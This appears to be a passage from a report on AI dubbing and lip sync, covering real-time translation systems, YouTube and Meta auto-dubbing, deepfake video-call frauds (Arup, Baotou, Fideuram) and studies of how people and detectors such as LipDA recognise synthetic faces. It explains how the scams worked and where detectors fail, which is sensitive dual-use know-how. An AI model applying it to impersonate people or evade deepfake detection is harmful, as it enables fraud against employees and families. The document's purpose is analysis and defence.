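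Their formula for the delay is also too optimistic. It takes the slowest of the three audio stages and adds about 20 ms for synchronisation, which describes the throughput of the queue. A single sentence still has to pass through all three stages, because the translator can't start until it has text.

In the user test, 24 people each watched ten recorded clips and rated them from 1 to 5. The parallel system scored higher than the baseline on lip sync (4.2 against 3.1), naturalness of the translation (4.4 against 2.8) and overall (4.3 against 2.9). Nobody held a conversation through the system, so the ratings don't measure whether callers would tolerate the delay.

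### Sharing translations in a large meeting

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues focused on the number of people on a call. If every participant gets a private translation of every other participant, a ten-person meeting needs 10 × 9 = 90 copies of the whole processing chain. Their design lets only one person speak at a time, which cuts the number to nine. Listeners who want the same language share a copy, so nine listeners who want three languages between them need only three copies.

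The drawback is that nobody can interrupt. The researchers argue that formal meetings already depend on taking turns, and that several overlapping translations would be unintelligible anyway. They don't specify how the turn passes from one speaker to the next, which in practice would determine how natural the meeting feels. Their published procedure is also somewhat wasteful, because it starts a copy for each language that listeners have chosen, including the speaker's own, which needs no translation.

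To keep playback smooth, the system cuts the speech into fixed-length segments and translates each one while the previous one plays. The A100 kept up with playback when segments lasted 3 s, and the RTX 4060 when they lasted 8 s. A T4, an older cloud GPU, needed 12.70 s for 8 s of speech, so a listener would fall almost 5 s further behind with every segment.

Fixed segments can end mid-sentence. The team ran all its timing tests on German-to-English translation, where a segment is likely to end before the verb, and did not measure translation accuracy.

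### A delay budget

The "startup delay" that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues report, 2.3 s on the A100, covers processing only. A live listener also has to wait while the speaker says the segment:

| Part of the delay | A100, 3 s segments | RTX 4060, 8 s segments |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker says the segment | 3.00 s | 8.00 s |
| Recognition, translation, voice and lip sync | 2.29 s | 6.55 s |
| Total, without transmission | 5.29 s | 14.55 s |

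The better total is about 35 times the 150 ms delay below which the ITU considers a call to feel immediate. The delay applies to both the question and the answer in a conversation. If someone asks a 3 s question and the other person answers at once with a 3 s sentence, the first speaker waits 10.6 s after finishing the question to hear the start of the answer.

The parallel system has a longer delay by the same calculation. A 3 s sentence takes up to about 8.4 s, made up of 3 s of speech, half a second of silence before the program looks for the end of the sentence, and up to 4.9 s of processing. The real figure may be lower, since the video branch can work while the person talks.

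How far could faster computing shrink this? On the A100, the published times fit a simple formula, in which t is the length of the segment in seconds:

processing time = 1.66 + 0.21 · t

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues attribute the fixed 1.66 s of processing time mostly to loading and starting the models. With this fixed time included, the shortest segment that can be processed as fast as it plays is 1.66 ÷ 0.79 = 2.1 s, for a total delay of about 4.2 s. A service that kept its models loaded might avoid much of the 1.66 s, but it would still have to wait for enough of the sentence to be spoken before translating it, and a faster GPU would not shorten that wait.

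The published times may be smoothed. The five A100 times fit the formula to the hundredth of a second, and the five RTX 4060 times fit a similar one (4.23 + 0.29 · t) just as exactly, yet the three runs behind each average varied by 0.03 to 0.10 s. Averages of runs that vary this much would normally scatter more, so I would not read much into the second decimal place.

Thirty people rated the system, and the researchers conclude that users accept a predictable wait in return for smooth playback. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the wait 4.85 at 2.3 s, 4.60 at 6.6 s and 4.15 at 12.7 s. This is weak evidence about calls because they were watching prepared clips, not waiting for an answer. The researchers also reminded them of the benefit of smooth video before asking about the delay. Picture quality got the lowest scores, between 3.25 and 3.33, which the team blames on Wav2Lip. A streaming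 model such as Lip Forcing might look better and add only about a third of a second before its first frames, but neither team tried one.

### Dubbing on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram

The large platforms mostly avoid the delay problem because they dub finished recordings. YouTube's service grew out of Aloud, a tool that Google's in-house incubator released in March 2022 and that initially supported only Spanish and Portuguese. YouTube formally launched automatic dubbing in December 2024 and opened it to all creators in February 2026. In August 2025, Meta launched translation for Reels, its short videos on Facebook and Instagram.

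The two services differ most in who starts the process. YouTube dubs by default, while Meta's creators have to ask for it:

| | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram Reels |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | On by default for eligible creators, who can turn it off | The creator turns it on |
| Who may use it | Eligible channels, for videos of up to 120 minutes | Facebook creators with at least 1,000 followers, and public Instagram accounts where Meta AI is available |
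| Languages | English into 20 languages, most others only into English | 14 announced for each platform |
| Voice | Synthetic, with the speaker's pitch and intonation in some languages | Imitates the creator's voice |
| Lip sync | Experimental, for selected channels | Optional |
| Check before publishing | Optional | Optional |
| Label | "auto-dubbed" in the video description | "Translated with Meta AI" on the reel |

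YouTube can dub a video in Thai or Swahili only into English. It supports a few language pairs that don't include English, such as Portuguese to Spanish and Korean to Indonesian. Meta (2025) began with English and Spanish, then added Hindi and Portuguese, and has since updated its announcement with more languages. It added five Indian languages in January 2026. In June it announced Arabic, Indonesian, French, Thai and Vietnamese for Facebook, and in July French, German, Italian, Japanese and Korean for Instagram.

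Lip sync on YouTube is still a small trial. Creator Handbook's *YouTube tests AI lip syncing to complement auto dubs* describes a pilot in five languages at up to 1080p, for which YouTube might charge a fee. Jacobs's *YouTube introduces AI lip-syncing to auto-dubbed videos* gives 20 languages for the initial launch, perhaps confusing the pilot with the company's longer-term plan. In May 2026, PPC Land's *YouTube auto dubbing tops 6M daily viewers, expands to 27 languages* still described lip sync as a pilot. So in nearly all dubbed videos on YouTube, the speaker's mouth movements still match the original language.

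Lip sync is a standard option on Meta's platforms. According to Instagram's *Expanding Translations to More Languages to Help You Reach Bigger Audiences*, creators can turn on translation before publishing and then add lip sync in the settings. They can also ask to approve each version first. Instagram advises them to face forward, speak clearly and keep their mouths uncovered, which is consistent with the difficulty lip-sync models have with hands, microphones and turned heads.

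#### Whose consent counts

Both companies let the account holder decide whether to dub a video. On YouTube, the account holder may never have made that choice, because dubbing is on by default and YouTube may also dub older videos over time. Neither company's dubbing instructions mention consent from other people in the video.

This matters more as the services handle more speakers. Instagram at first told creators to translate only reels with one speaker. Meta's system can now translate two if they don't talk over each other, according to a TechCrunch report that Rijo cites. An interviewer could therefore publish a reel in which a guest seems to speak fluent Japanese, even if the guest never agreed to the wording and the interviewer can't check it. Microsoft's photo avatars, by contrast, require a consent video from the person pictured.

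Creators can't directly correct mistakes in a YouTube dub. They can read the transcript and then publish, unpublish or delete the dub, or generate it again after fixing the language setting. As of May 2026, YouTube was working on tools for adjusting dubs (YouTube, 2026).

#### Labels and viewers' complaints

YouTube puts its "auto-dubbed" label in the description, where viewers may miss it. Its help page describes no separate label for altered lips. Under YouTube's general rules on AI disclosure, creators can't change the disclosure on content made with the platform's own AI tools, and those who repeatedly fail to disclose may face penalties (*Disclosing use of GenAI content*). Meta labels the reel itself, and viewers can choose "Don't translate" in the settings menu.

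Jacobs writes that YouTube's automatic dubbing and translation have long been controversial because they change the original video without the viewer asking. In February 2026, YouTube partly addressed this by adding a setting for preferred languages. Its *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* acknowledges that one approach does not suit everyone and presents the setting as a way to hear videos in their original language. In November, *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* (Corbett, 2026) reported that viewers might still be hearing an AI voice without realising it, and that language settings prevent only some of the dubbing.

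The complaints also affect how to read YouTube's figures, which measure reach better than approval. The company counted more than 6 million people a day who watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video in December 2025. In a February 2025 letter, chief executive Neal Mohan said that, for videos with dubbed audio, over 40% of watch time came from viewers who chose a dubbed language. But YouTube selects a language from a person's watch history unless they change it, so some of those viewers may not have chosen the dubbed language themselves.

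Neither company's announcements include translation error rates or lip-sync scores. Meta's announcements also don't give the total number of viewers or translated reels, although each creator can see their views by language.

#### Live broadcasts

YouTube's automatic dubbing of uploaded videos and the translation of Reels both work on recordings. In September 2026 YouTube announced real-time dubbing for live broadcasts, but *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades* (Qureshi, 2026) gives no start date and does not mention lip sync. Live broadcasts are easier to dub than calls because viewers can hear the dub several seconds late without holding up a conversation.

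## The Arup fraud and later scams by video call

In the best-known fraud by fake video call, criminals stole HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in January 2024 from Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm with more than 18,000 employees. Hong Kong police believe they made the video in advance. That would have avoided the wait for someone to speak, which causes most of the delay in live translation.

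### The meeting and the transfers

The fraud began in mid-January with a message to a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office. The message appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but Fortune (2024) reports that he put his doubts aside after joining a group video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues.

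According to the South China Morning Post, he made 15 transfers, averaging about HK$13 million each, to five bank accounts over a week. He realised it was a scam only when he contacted headquarters, about a week later, according to Business Insider.

Police announced the case in early February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* quotes Arup's statement that "fake voices and images were used". The fraud relied on the employee's cooperation, and Arup said that the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems.

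### Police described a recording

Kong, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, reported that police found everyone on the call except the victim was fake. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

Hong Kong's Security Secretary gave the same account in June 2024 in *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator. According to the reply, the fraudster gave instructions in the meeting, ended it on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. Police believed the video was a recording, but the investigation was still open. The account had not changed in four months, however, and Arup's statement is consistent with it.

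The case is therefore poor evidence about the danger of real-time systems. Someone making a recording can use slow software, throw away bad results and try again, so VidDub's 27 minutes of processing for a ten-minute video would not have been a problem. A live diffusion system is also less likely because the fraud came three months before Microsoft published VASA-1.

Police did not say which kind of software the fraudsters used. They said the fraudsters started with public video and audio of the people they impersonated, some of it from YouTube. The fraudsters could have used visual dubbing to put new words into that footage, or they could have used a face swap or an animated still picture. The software may have used diffusion, but nobody has documented that it did.

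### Other cases on the Hong Kong police list

The legislator had asked about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024. Police had kept separate figures on such scams since 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024, only one of them from that quarter. The study may have counted something broader, such as failed attempts to pass online identity checks.

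In the earliest case on the list, a gang allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000 between September 2022 and July 2023. The case did not involve impersonating a boss. Police arrested nine people.

The latest case resembled the Arup fraud. On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the finance chief in Britain. They then met by video for nearly 30 minutes, and the impostor told the employee to send nearly HK$4 million to a local account. Police believe the suspect altered public videos and played them during the meeting. Half an hour is a long time for a recording to pass as a live call, but the reply does not state whether the employee asked any questions.

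### The $622,000 theft dates from 2023

The clearest report of face swapping in a video call comes from China. On 20 April 2023, a company representative surnamed Guo received a WeChat video call from someone who seemed to be a friend and who said he needed money for a deposit on a project bid. Guo sent 4.3 million yuan from a company account. Police in Baotou said the caller had used AI to swap his face and mimic the friend's voice, according to Yicai Global (2023).

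Guo discovered the fraud when he found that his real friend knew nothing about the request. China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023) reports that police and the bank stopped 3.37 million yuan, or 78% of the total, but the other 931,600 yuan was already gone.

A report from Beijing in The Tribune that May converted Guo's loss to $622,000. The figure reappeared in September 2026 in CaraComp's *Deepfake video call* (2026), under a headline about police warning after a $622,000 theft. CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, had combined Guo's loss with a separate fake call in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, after which police there issued a new warning. CaraComp gives no amount for the Himachal Pradesh call.

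It is unclear whether the Baotou call was live. The "friend" explained what he needed and Guo agreed, which fits a person performing behind a swapped face. However, the police accounts don't mention how long the call lasted or whether the caller answered questions, so it could also have been a short recording.

### The Hong Kong romance ring

In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people in a raid on an industrial unit. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026), which cites CNN and police, describes a gang that posed as attractive women and first sent texts that seemed to have gone to the wrong number. Its members later used AI-made faces on video calls and steered men in Taiwan, Singapore, India and elsewhere towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. Police estimated that the gang took more than $46 million.

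Stone does not explain how the gang made the video. They may have used face swapping, which would suit a scam where the victim expects a conversation, but this is a guess. It is unclear how much of the $46 million depended on video, because the gang also used much older confidence tricks, such as friendly messages and a fake investment platform.

This gang also had an easier task than the people who deceived Arup. Its victims had never met the women, so the face only had to look real, without matching anyone they knew.

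### €95 million lost without a video call

In February 2026, Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, sent about €95 million ($108 million) to fraudsters, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). Fideuram lost about four times as much as Arup, and the reports of the fraud mention no fake video.

Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) follows the account in the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which broke the story. The fraudsters used three channels:

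1. A WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asked Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, for urgent transfers to secure a foreign deal.
2. A man then telephoned in the voice of a lawyer whom Molesini knew personally, and offered to act as intermediary.
3. Emails that looked like the law firm's own gave the details of the foreign accounts.

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), a secondhand account of a Milan court's seizure decree, describes a fourth step. Someone posing as Fideuram's own chief executive messaged the head of finance and told him to expect an urgent, confidential request from Molesini. When the real Molesini made the request, it seemed to confirm the message.

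The bank made 11 transfers between 23 and 25 February. On the third day, the Portuguese bank that had received some of the money told Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered €42.6 million from Hong Kong, and the Portuguese bank blocked another €13.1 million. By Williams's figures, that leaves about €39.5 million missing, while Reuters and the Italian newspapers put the loss at about €36 million.

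The cloned voice is the only AI element that the reports describe in any detail. Il Post cautiously attributes it to *Corriere*'s reconstruction of the investigation. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) adds that Molesini recognised the lawyer's voice, which makes cloning likely, although a good mimic could also have fooled him. The newspaper presents the cloned voice as an advance on earlier scams, which had already cost the Italian companies Sisal and Maire Tecnimont €5.5 million and €18 million.

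### Recorded clips of familiar people

Criminals have reportedly continued to use recordings since the Arup fraud. According to CaraComp's *Deepfake Korea* (2026), the US Justice Department described North Korean hackers who used video calls to play pre-recorded clips of people their victims knew. They then talked the victims into clicking on something or sending money. The calls helped the hackers take more than $400 million in cryptocurrency.

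This is a software vendor's summary of an official account, so the details may be inexact. The word "helped" also leaves open how much of the money depended on the calls. Still, the method is close to the one Hong Kong police described, and it too needs no live generation.

### What kind of fake was it?

The table separates the evidence on each case. "Not stated" means that the police, company or press accounts above leave the question open.

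| Case | Loss or takings | Picture | Voice | Live or recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong loan ring, 2022–23 | HK$200,000 | Face swapping, according to police | Not stated | Not stated |
| Baotou, April 2023 | 4.3 million yuan | Face swapping, according to police | AI imitation, according to police | Probably live |
| Arup, January 2024 | HK$200 million | Made from public footage, method not stated | Fake, according to Arup | Recorded, according to police |
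| Hong Kong trading company, May 2024 | Nearly HK$4 million | Altered public footage, method not stated | Not stated | Recorded, according to police |
| Hong Kong romance ring, October 2024 | Over $46 million | AI-made faces, method not stated | Not stated | Video calls, method not stated |
| Fideuram, February 2026 | €95 million | No video reported | Cloned, according to press reports | Telephone call |

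Police named face swapping in two of the six cases. Neither police nor the company involved described a face driven by speech alone, live or recorded, in any of them. The technique could still have been used, since Arup's fraudsters had public footage and fake voices, the two ingredients of visual dubbing, and may well have combined them.

A criminal may prefer a face swap to portrait animation in a live conversation because the person behind the face can nod, laugh or look away at the right moment. A portrait-animation model has to predict those reactions, and it also adds a delay when driven by a live voice, about 1.4 s for LeapTalk.

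Police may use the term "face swapping" less precisely than research papers do. A victim can't tell from memory which program made a familiar face, and investigators may need a recording or the suspect's computer to find out. Police made arrests in the loan case, so they had a better chance of identifying the software there than in the Arup case, where they had arrested nobody when they first described the recording.

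### The FBI's count of AI-related complaints

Individual cases give little idea of how common these frauds are. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public, and its 2025 Internet Crime Report, by IC3 (2026), is the first to have a section on AI. PPC Land gives the totals:

| | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion |
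| Complaints mentioning AI | 22,364 | nearly $893 million |
| Share mentioning AI | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The average loss in a complaint mentioning AI was about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. This doesn't mean AI doubled the losses, because $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%, came from investment scams, which tend to cause large losses with or without AI.

The published totals do not separate fake video calls from other uses of AI, so the calls' share of the $893 million is unknown. That sum covers several kinds of deception, including videos of celebrities promoting investments on social media. Cloned voices of relatives in distress accounted for just over $5 million, according to Stone. The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals were generating video for real-time chats with supposed company executives.

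#### What the count misses

According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI acknowledges that its count of AI-assisted fraud may be too low, partly because victims who never suspect AI won't mention it. Only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams had a confirmed link to AI. The remaining $8 billion is not an estimate of hidden AI fraud, because criminals ran investment scams long before they had these tools, and many of these scams still need only a website and a persuasive message.

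The count also misses people and companies that don't complain. Businesses have reasons to keep quiet, and even serious cases can take months to become public. About four months after the fraud, Arup confirmed that it was the victim. Fideuram's loss became public seven months after the transfers. Before that, in March, the bank had announced its chairman's resignation as a personal matter.

#### What the count includes

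Some victims may wrongly blame AI for a stolen photograph, an ordinary video clip or a human impostor, and their complaints are not forensic findings. Other complaints may mention AI only because the scam advertised an "AI" trading program.

The total also includes the full loss from each complaint, even if AI contributed little. If someone sends $100,000 to a fake trading platform after two months of messages and one fake video call, the full amount counts as AI-related. The figure is best read as losses in frauds where the victim noticed or suspected AI, and it could overstate or understate the losses AI caused.

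IC3 lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. This is more than three times the losses from all complaints mentioning AI. The two categories may overlap, since a fraud like the one against Arup could belong to both.

### Why a second channel works

A scammer with pictures of a person and good software can produce a convincing face in a video call. The face is therefore weak evidence of who controls the call, as are the account, phone number and meeting link, which the scammer chose. It is safer to contact the person by a route the scammer did not supply, such as a number the victim already had.

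To get past that check, the scammer would have to intercept the call to the real person, and better video doesn't help with that. Suppose that a fake face convinces nine victims in ten, and that a scammer can intercept the second call one time in a hundred. If the two are independent, the fraud succeeds

0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 0.9% of the time

With the second call, a perfect face would raise the scammer's success rate only to 1%. Without it, the same improvement would raise the rate from 90% to 100%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the second call stays useful as fake video improves, however well people can spot fakes.

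Two of the frauds came to light through this kind of contact, but only after the victims had sent the money. Arup's employee spoke to headquarters, and Guo spoke to his friend. Molesini had a chance to catch the fraud earlier, because the first WhatsApp message came from a different number from the one he knew, but the familiar tone convinced him. A call to the chief executive's usual number would probably have ended the fraud on the first day.

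#### When a confirmation is not independent

The Fideuram case also shows how a second channel can fail. Molesini received a message, a phone call and emails that were all consistent, and his head of finance received a separate message. These contacts seemed to confirm one another, but the fraudsters had started all of them. Requiring two people to approve a payment didn't help either, because the fraudsters had prepared both of them.

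The person checking therefore has to start the contact, using details that don't come from the request. For phone calls, Age UK's *AI scams* likewise recommends hanging up, waiting a few minutes and calling back on a number found independently, because criminals can fake the number on the screen.

Families can also agree on a code word in advance, as Stone suggests. Scammers can copy a person's face and voice from public videos, but those videos don't contain a code word the person has never said in public.

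#### Testing the caller on screen

Hong Kong police also suggest asking the caller to turn their head and asking questions to check their identity. Either test should expose a simple recording, which can't respond to a new request. A live face swap is harder to catch this way, because the person behind it can turn and answer. The image may still distort when they turn, but developers are trying to fix this.

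A junior employee may not want to ask the finance chief to prove that he is real, especially in front of colleagues. If the company requires a call back for every unusual payment, the employee can follow the rule without accusing anyone.

Scammers try to prevent such checks with secrecy and haste. The message to Arup's employee concerned a secret transaction, and the requests to Fideuram were urgent and confidential. A delay of even a few minutes works against them. After a payment is sent, the receiving bank may still be able to block it if the warning arrives while the money is in the account, according to Il Post.

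Calling back does not protect against every scam in this section. If a criminal has taken over the real person's phone or email account, the criminal receives any message sent to it. The men deceived by the Hong Kong romance ring had no older number to call, because the women did not exist. They could instead have checked the investment platform with a financial regulator or someone else the gang had not introduced.

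## How well people and software recognise synthetic talking faces

People miss many fake videos, and they feel about as sure when judging a fake as when judging a real one. This makes it useful to call someone back on a known number, which works even if nobody can tell that the face on screen is fake.

### How often viewers spot a fake

Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed 195 people aged 21 to 40 four short clips each, two real and two fake. They drew the clips from a set of 20 they had collected from YouTube and other public sources, all showing public figures speaking. The fakes included lip-syncing, face swaps and facial reenactment, in which one person's expressions control another person's face. For each clip, participants judged whether it was real, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and ticked the clues they had used.

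Viewers were right 76% of the time. They recognised 79% of the real videos and 72% of the fakes, mistaking a fake for a real video in 108 of 390 viewings of fakes. Their average confidence was almost identical for real videos (3.57) and fakes (3.56).

Chen and Goh also measured how closely confidence matched accuracy. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between the two, giving larger groups more weight:

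calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

When Chen and Goh pooled everyone's answers, the error was almost the same for fakes (0.14) and real videos (0.13). They also scored each person separately, but on only two clips of each kind, so one wrong answer changes a score a lot. The averages of those scores were 0.32 for fakes and 0.24 for real videos, which is weak evidence that people misjudge themselves more on fakes.

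In about 80% of the viewings of fake videos, participants combined what they saw, what they heard and what they already knew. This did not help them spot fakes. People who used all three kinds of clue were right 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people who relied on one kind, although the second figure is based on only 17 viewings and the difference could be chance. On real videos, people who used all three were right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for people who relied on one. Chen and Goh suggest that the face, voice and content all agree in a real video, so each check supports the others.

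They also report that facial appearance was the most useful clue for spotting fakes, with 84% accuracy. That implies about 275 correct answers from people who looked at the face, but their own totals show only 267 from everyone who used any visual clue. People may also tick "odd-looking face" because they have already decided a video is fake.

#### Practice helps a little

In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues tested whether feedback helps people judge if a clip is fake. They recruited 110 people online to watch 40 clips from each of two research collections, FakeAVCeleb (2021) and the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC, 2020). Half the clips in each set were fake. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and later judged the same clips again in a new order.

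| | FakeAVCeleb, first time | FakeAVCeleb, second time | DFDC, first time | DFDC, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.3% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| Fakes taken for real | 49.0% | 38.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% |
| Real clips taken for fake | 24.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.1% |

On first viewing, participants correctly identified about half of the fakes, roughly what they would get by guessing. After seeing the right answers they improved, but they still got almost a third of the clips wrong, and about one in five of their correct first answers became incorrect. Their average confidence across both rounds was 78% for FakeAVCeleb and 77% for DFDC, about 12 and 13 points above their accuracy.

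Participants may have improved only because they remembered the clips, which they saw twice. Hashmi and colleagues did not test them on new fakes, so the study doesn't show that they got better at recognising fakes in general.

These participants caught only about half of the fakes, compared with 72% in Chen and Goh, even though their clips came from older generators. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, since viewers can compare a politician's voice and opinions with what they remember. FakeAVCeleb also includes fakes that change only the voice, which viewers cannot detect from the picture alone.

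#### Recognising a particular person

Fraud victims usually ask themselves whether they are talking to their boss, not whether the video is synthetic. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people at a US university this kind of question. Each watched 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds and answered questions such as whether the speaker was Barack Obama. The researchers didn't mention deepfakes until afterwards. Half the clips were not authentic footage of the named person. Most of these were face swaps, and the others showed real people who looked like a celebrity.

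Participants accepted 26.7% of these clips as the named person. The rate was 31.9% for face swaps of famous people, 7.7% for look-alikes and 20.4% for actors whom participants knew only from a short introductory video. Participants also rejected 28% of the genuine clips of those actors, compared with 10% for famous people, so the lower acceptance rate for the actors reflects a greater tendency to say no and doesn't show that people are better at judging strangers.

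The researchers recorded participants' eye movements and, for 20 of them, the brain's electrical activity. Neither differed significantly between real videos and face swaps. Participants looked longer at clips they later rejected as fake, whether or not the clips were fake.

The paper's title overstates these results. Participants rejected 73% of the inauthentic clips, and a study of 20 people could easily miss a small difference in brain activity. The brain measure also covered whole seconds, so it would miss a brief reaction. Arisoy and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that did find one. Their participants weren't looking for fakes, which might also explain the different result.

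### What recorded clips show about live calls

None of these experiments involved a live call, and they differ from one in ways that pull in opposite directions.

Participants in the first two studies knew that some clips were fake, and half of the clips were. A finance employee on a video call has no such warning. If one call in 1,000 were fake, and the employee judged calls as accurately as the participants of Chen and Goh judged clips, then over 1,000 calls the employee would have a 72% chance of catching the fake but would also suspect about 210 genuine callers. Only about one suspicion in 290 would be right. Nobody could work like that for long, so people on real calls probably suspect far fewer callers and miss more fakes than the laboratory figures suggest.

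*Discussion Paper* (2023), on the threat of real-time deepfakes, notes that sound and video are often heavily compressed in calls, which weakens the traces that fakes leave behind. A small, blocky picture can hide a flaw that would be obvious in a good recording.

Someone on a video call can ask questions, and may know a colleague's habits much better than a celebrity's. So a viewer who is already suspicious could be better at recognising a synthetic face on a call than in a recorded clip.

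Sound also helps people recognise synthetic clips, but not everyone can use it. *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people in person with 30 clips each. When only the voice was manipulated, hearing participants judged 90.3% of clips correctly, compared with 79.4% for cochlear implant users and 41.2% for deaf participants. Hard-of-hearing participants did as well as hearing ones on these clips.

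Ratings of dubbing quality, such as those for VidDub, don't measure how well people recognise fakes, because the raters compare synthetic clips with one another. Controlled experiments in which people judge live fake calls are hard to find. Firc and colleagues ran live sessions with fake faces, but software judged them.

### LipDA: comparing the lips with the head

When people talk, their lips and heads move together. A speaker may nod slightly on a stressed word. She, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* that generators break this link. Speech largely determines the shape of the lips, but many head movements would suit the same sentence, so most generators get the two from separate sources. In visual dubbing, the head still moves in time with the original words while the lips form the new ones.

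She and colleagues express this as an approximation:

P(lips, head | speech, person) ≈ P(lips | speech, person) × P(head | speech, person)

A generator can treat lip and head movements as independent once the speech and the person are fixed, instead of modelling how likely they are to occur together. It can then produce convincing lips and a convincing head that don't match.

Their detector, LipDA, works as follows:

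1. A face tracker marks 468 points on the face in each frame.
2. The program takes five frames at a time, which is 0.2 s at 25 FPS.
3. One network turns the cropped pictures of the lips into a list of numbers.
4. Another network turns the movement of the 468 points into a list of the same length.
5. A classifier takes both lists and labels the frames real or fake.

During training, the program moves the two lists closer together for real videos and further apart for fakes. If d is the squared distance between them, the penalty is

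- for a real video, d
- for a fake video, max(0, γ − d)

Here γ is the distance that a fake should reach. With γ = 1, a fake at a distance of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.7, and a fake at 1.2 has none. The classifier has a separate penalty for wrong labels.

The detector relies on both the face points and the lip pictures it compares. In tests by She and colleagues on AVLips, a collection of lip-synced videos, the full detector was right 97.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74.8% without the face points and to 53.5%, close to guessing, without the lip pictures. With both but without the distance penalty, it was 80.6%.

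It is less clear that LipDA works for the reason given. The 468 points cover the whole face, including the mouth, so the "head" list also contains expression and lip position. Five frames last about as long as a syllable, which is short for a nod. The argument also fits some generators better than others. VASA-1 generates head pose and facial movement in one network, and Live Avatar generates the whole picture at once, so neither handles lips and head separately.

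#### Generators it has never seen

LipDA was trained on 1,614 real videos and 2,312 fakes from ten generators. With sound as an extra input, it correctly labelled 98.3% of the AVLips test videos as real or fake. But the AVLips fakes come from Wav2Lip and MakeItTalk, and LipDA had trained on fakes from both. The test therefore shows that it can handle new videos, but not whether it can handle new generators.

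For that, She and colleagues used five newer diffusion systems that they had left out of training. The table gives accuracy beside two older detectors that also use sound, where 50% is about what guessing would achieve:

| Generator | Fake videos | LipDA | SpeechForensics | LipFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSync | 100 | 95.5% | 90.0% | 51.2% |
| Wan-S2V | 85 | 88.2% | not reported | not reported |
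| Sonic | 300 | 87.8% | 80.8% | 48.6% |
| KDTalker | 300 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| InfiniteTalk | 300 | 78.8% | not reported | not reported |

LipDA did best, but it still got about one video in five wrong for InfiniteTalk. LipFD scored 95.3% on AVLips but did no better than guessing on the unfamiliar fakes in this test.

Even LipDA's figures may be too high. For Sonic, KDTalker and InfiniteTalk, She and colleagues made the fakes from still photographs and recordings of people reading sentences aloud, while the real clips came from AVLips, which draws on a different collection. A detector can gain accuracy by distinguishing between the sources, even if it detects no signs of fakery.

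The detectors NPR and FreqNet, which look for the fine image patterns left by older generators, gave real videos higher fakeness scores than fake ones. She et al. think this is because lip-sync generators smooth the mouth, while real lips have more fine texture and quicker movement.

#### Compression and other limits

LipDA's AUC (area under the curve) on AVLips was 0.996 both with and without medium-strength JPEG compression. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real video, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

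JPEG compresses each frame separately, while call software compresses video across frames and may reduce its resolution when the connection is poor, so the JPEG result is weak evidence about calls. LipDA also does worse when a speaker sits almost still, looks down or has their mouth covered for long, all of which happen in ordinary meetings. Its accuracy rises with video length and levels off at about eight seconds.

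#### Naming the generator

A second part of LipDA predicts which of five families of generator made a fake, and it was right 97.5% of the time. It also correctly assigned 97.5% of videos from LatentSync, a dubbing system that was not in its training data, to the diffusion family. This could help investigators in cases like Arup's, where police did not say what software the fraudsters used.

One of the researchers' own checks casts doubt on LipDA's ability to identify which generator made a video. A version that used only the sound was right 90.7% of the time. Lip-sync generators change only the picture, so the sound should contain almost no information about which one made the video. Most likely, the recordings in the test collection differ from one generator to another, and LipDA partly learned those differences.

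### LADDER: following points on the lips

The detector in *LADDER* (Chen and Xu, 2026) receives only the vertical positions of 64 points around the mouth, with no pictures or sound. A phone could therefore send a checking service these positions instead of video, although Chen and Xu warn that mouth movement can itself identify a person.

Whether a fake mouth moves more or less than a real one depends on the generator. Wav2Lip's mouths move 39% more than real speakers' mouths, and those of IP-LAP, another older generator, move 31% less. A detector that learns "too much movement means fake" will rate IP-LAP's videos as more genuine than real ones. Fifteen models that Chen and Xu trained all made this mistake on heavily compressed video.

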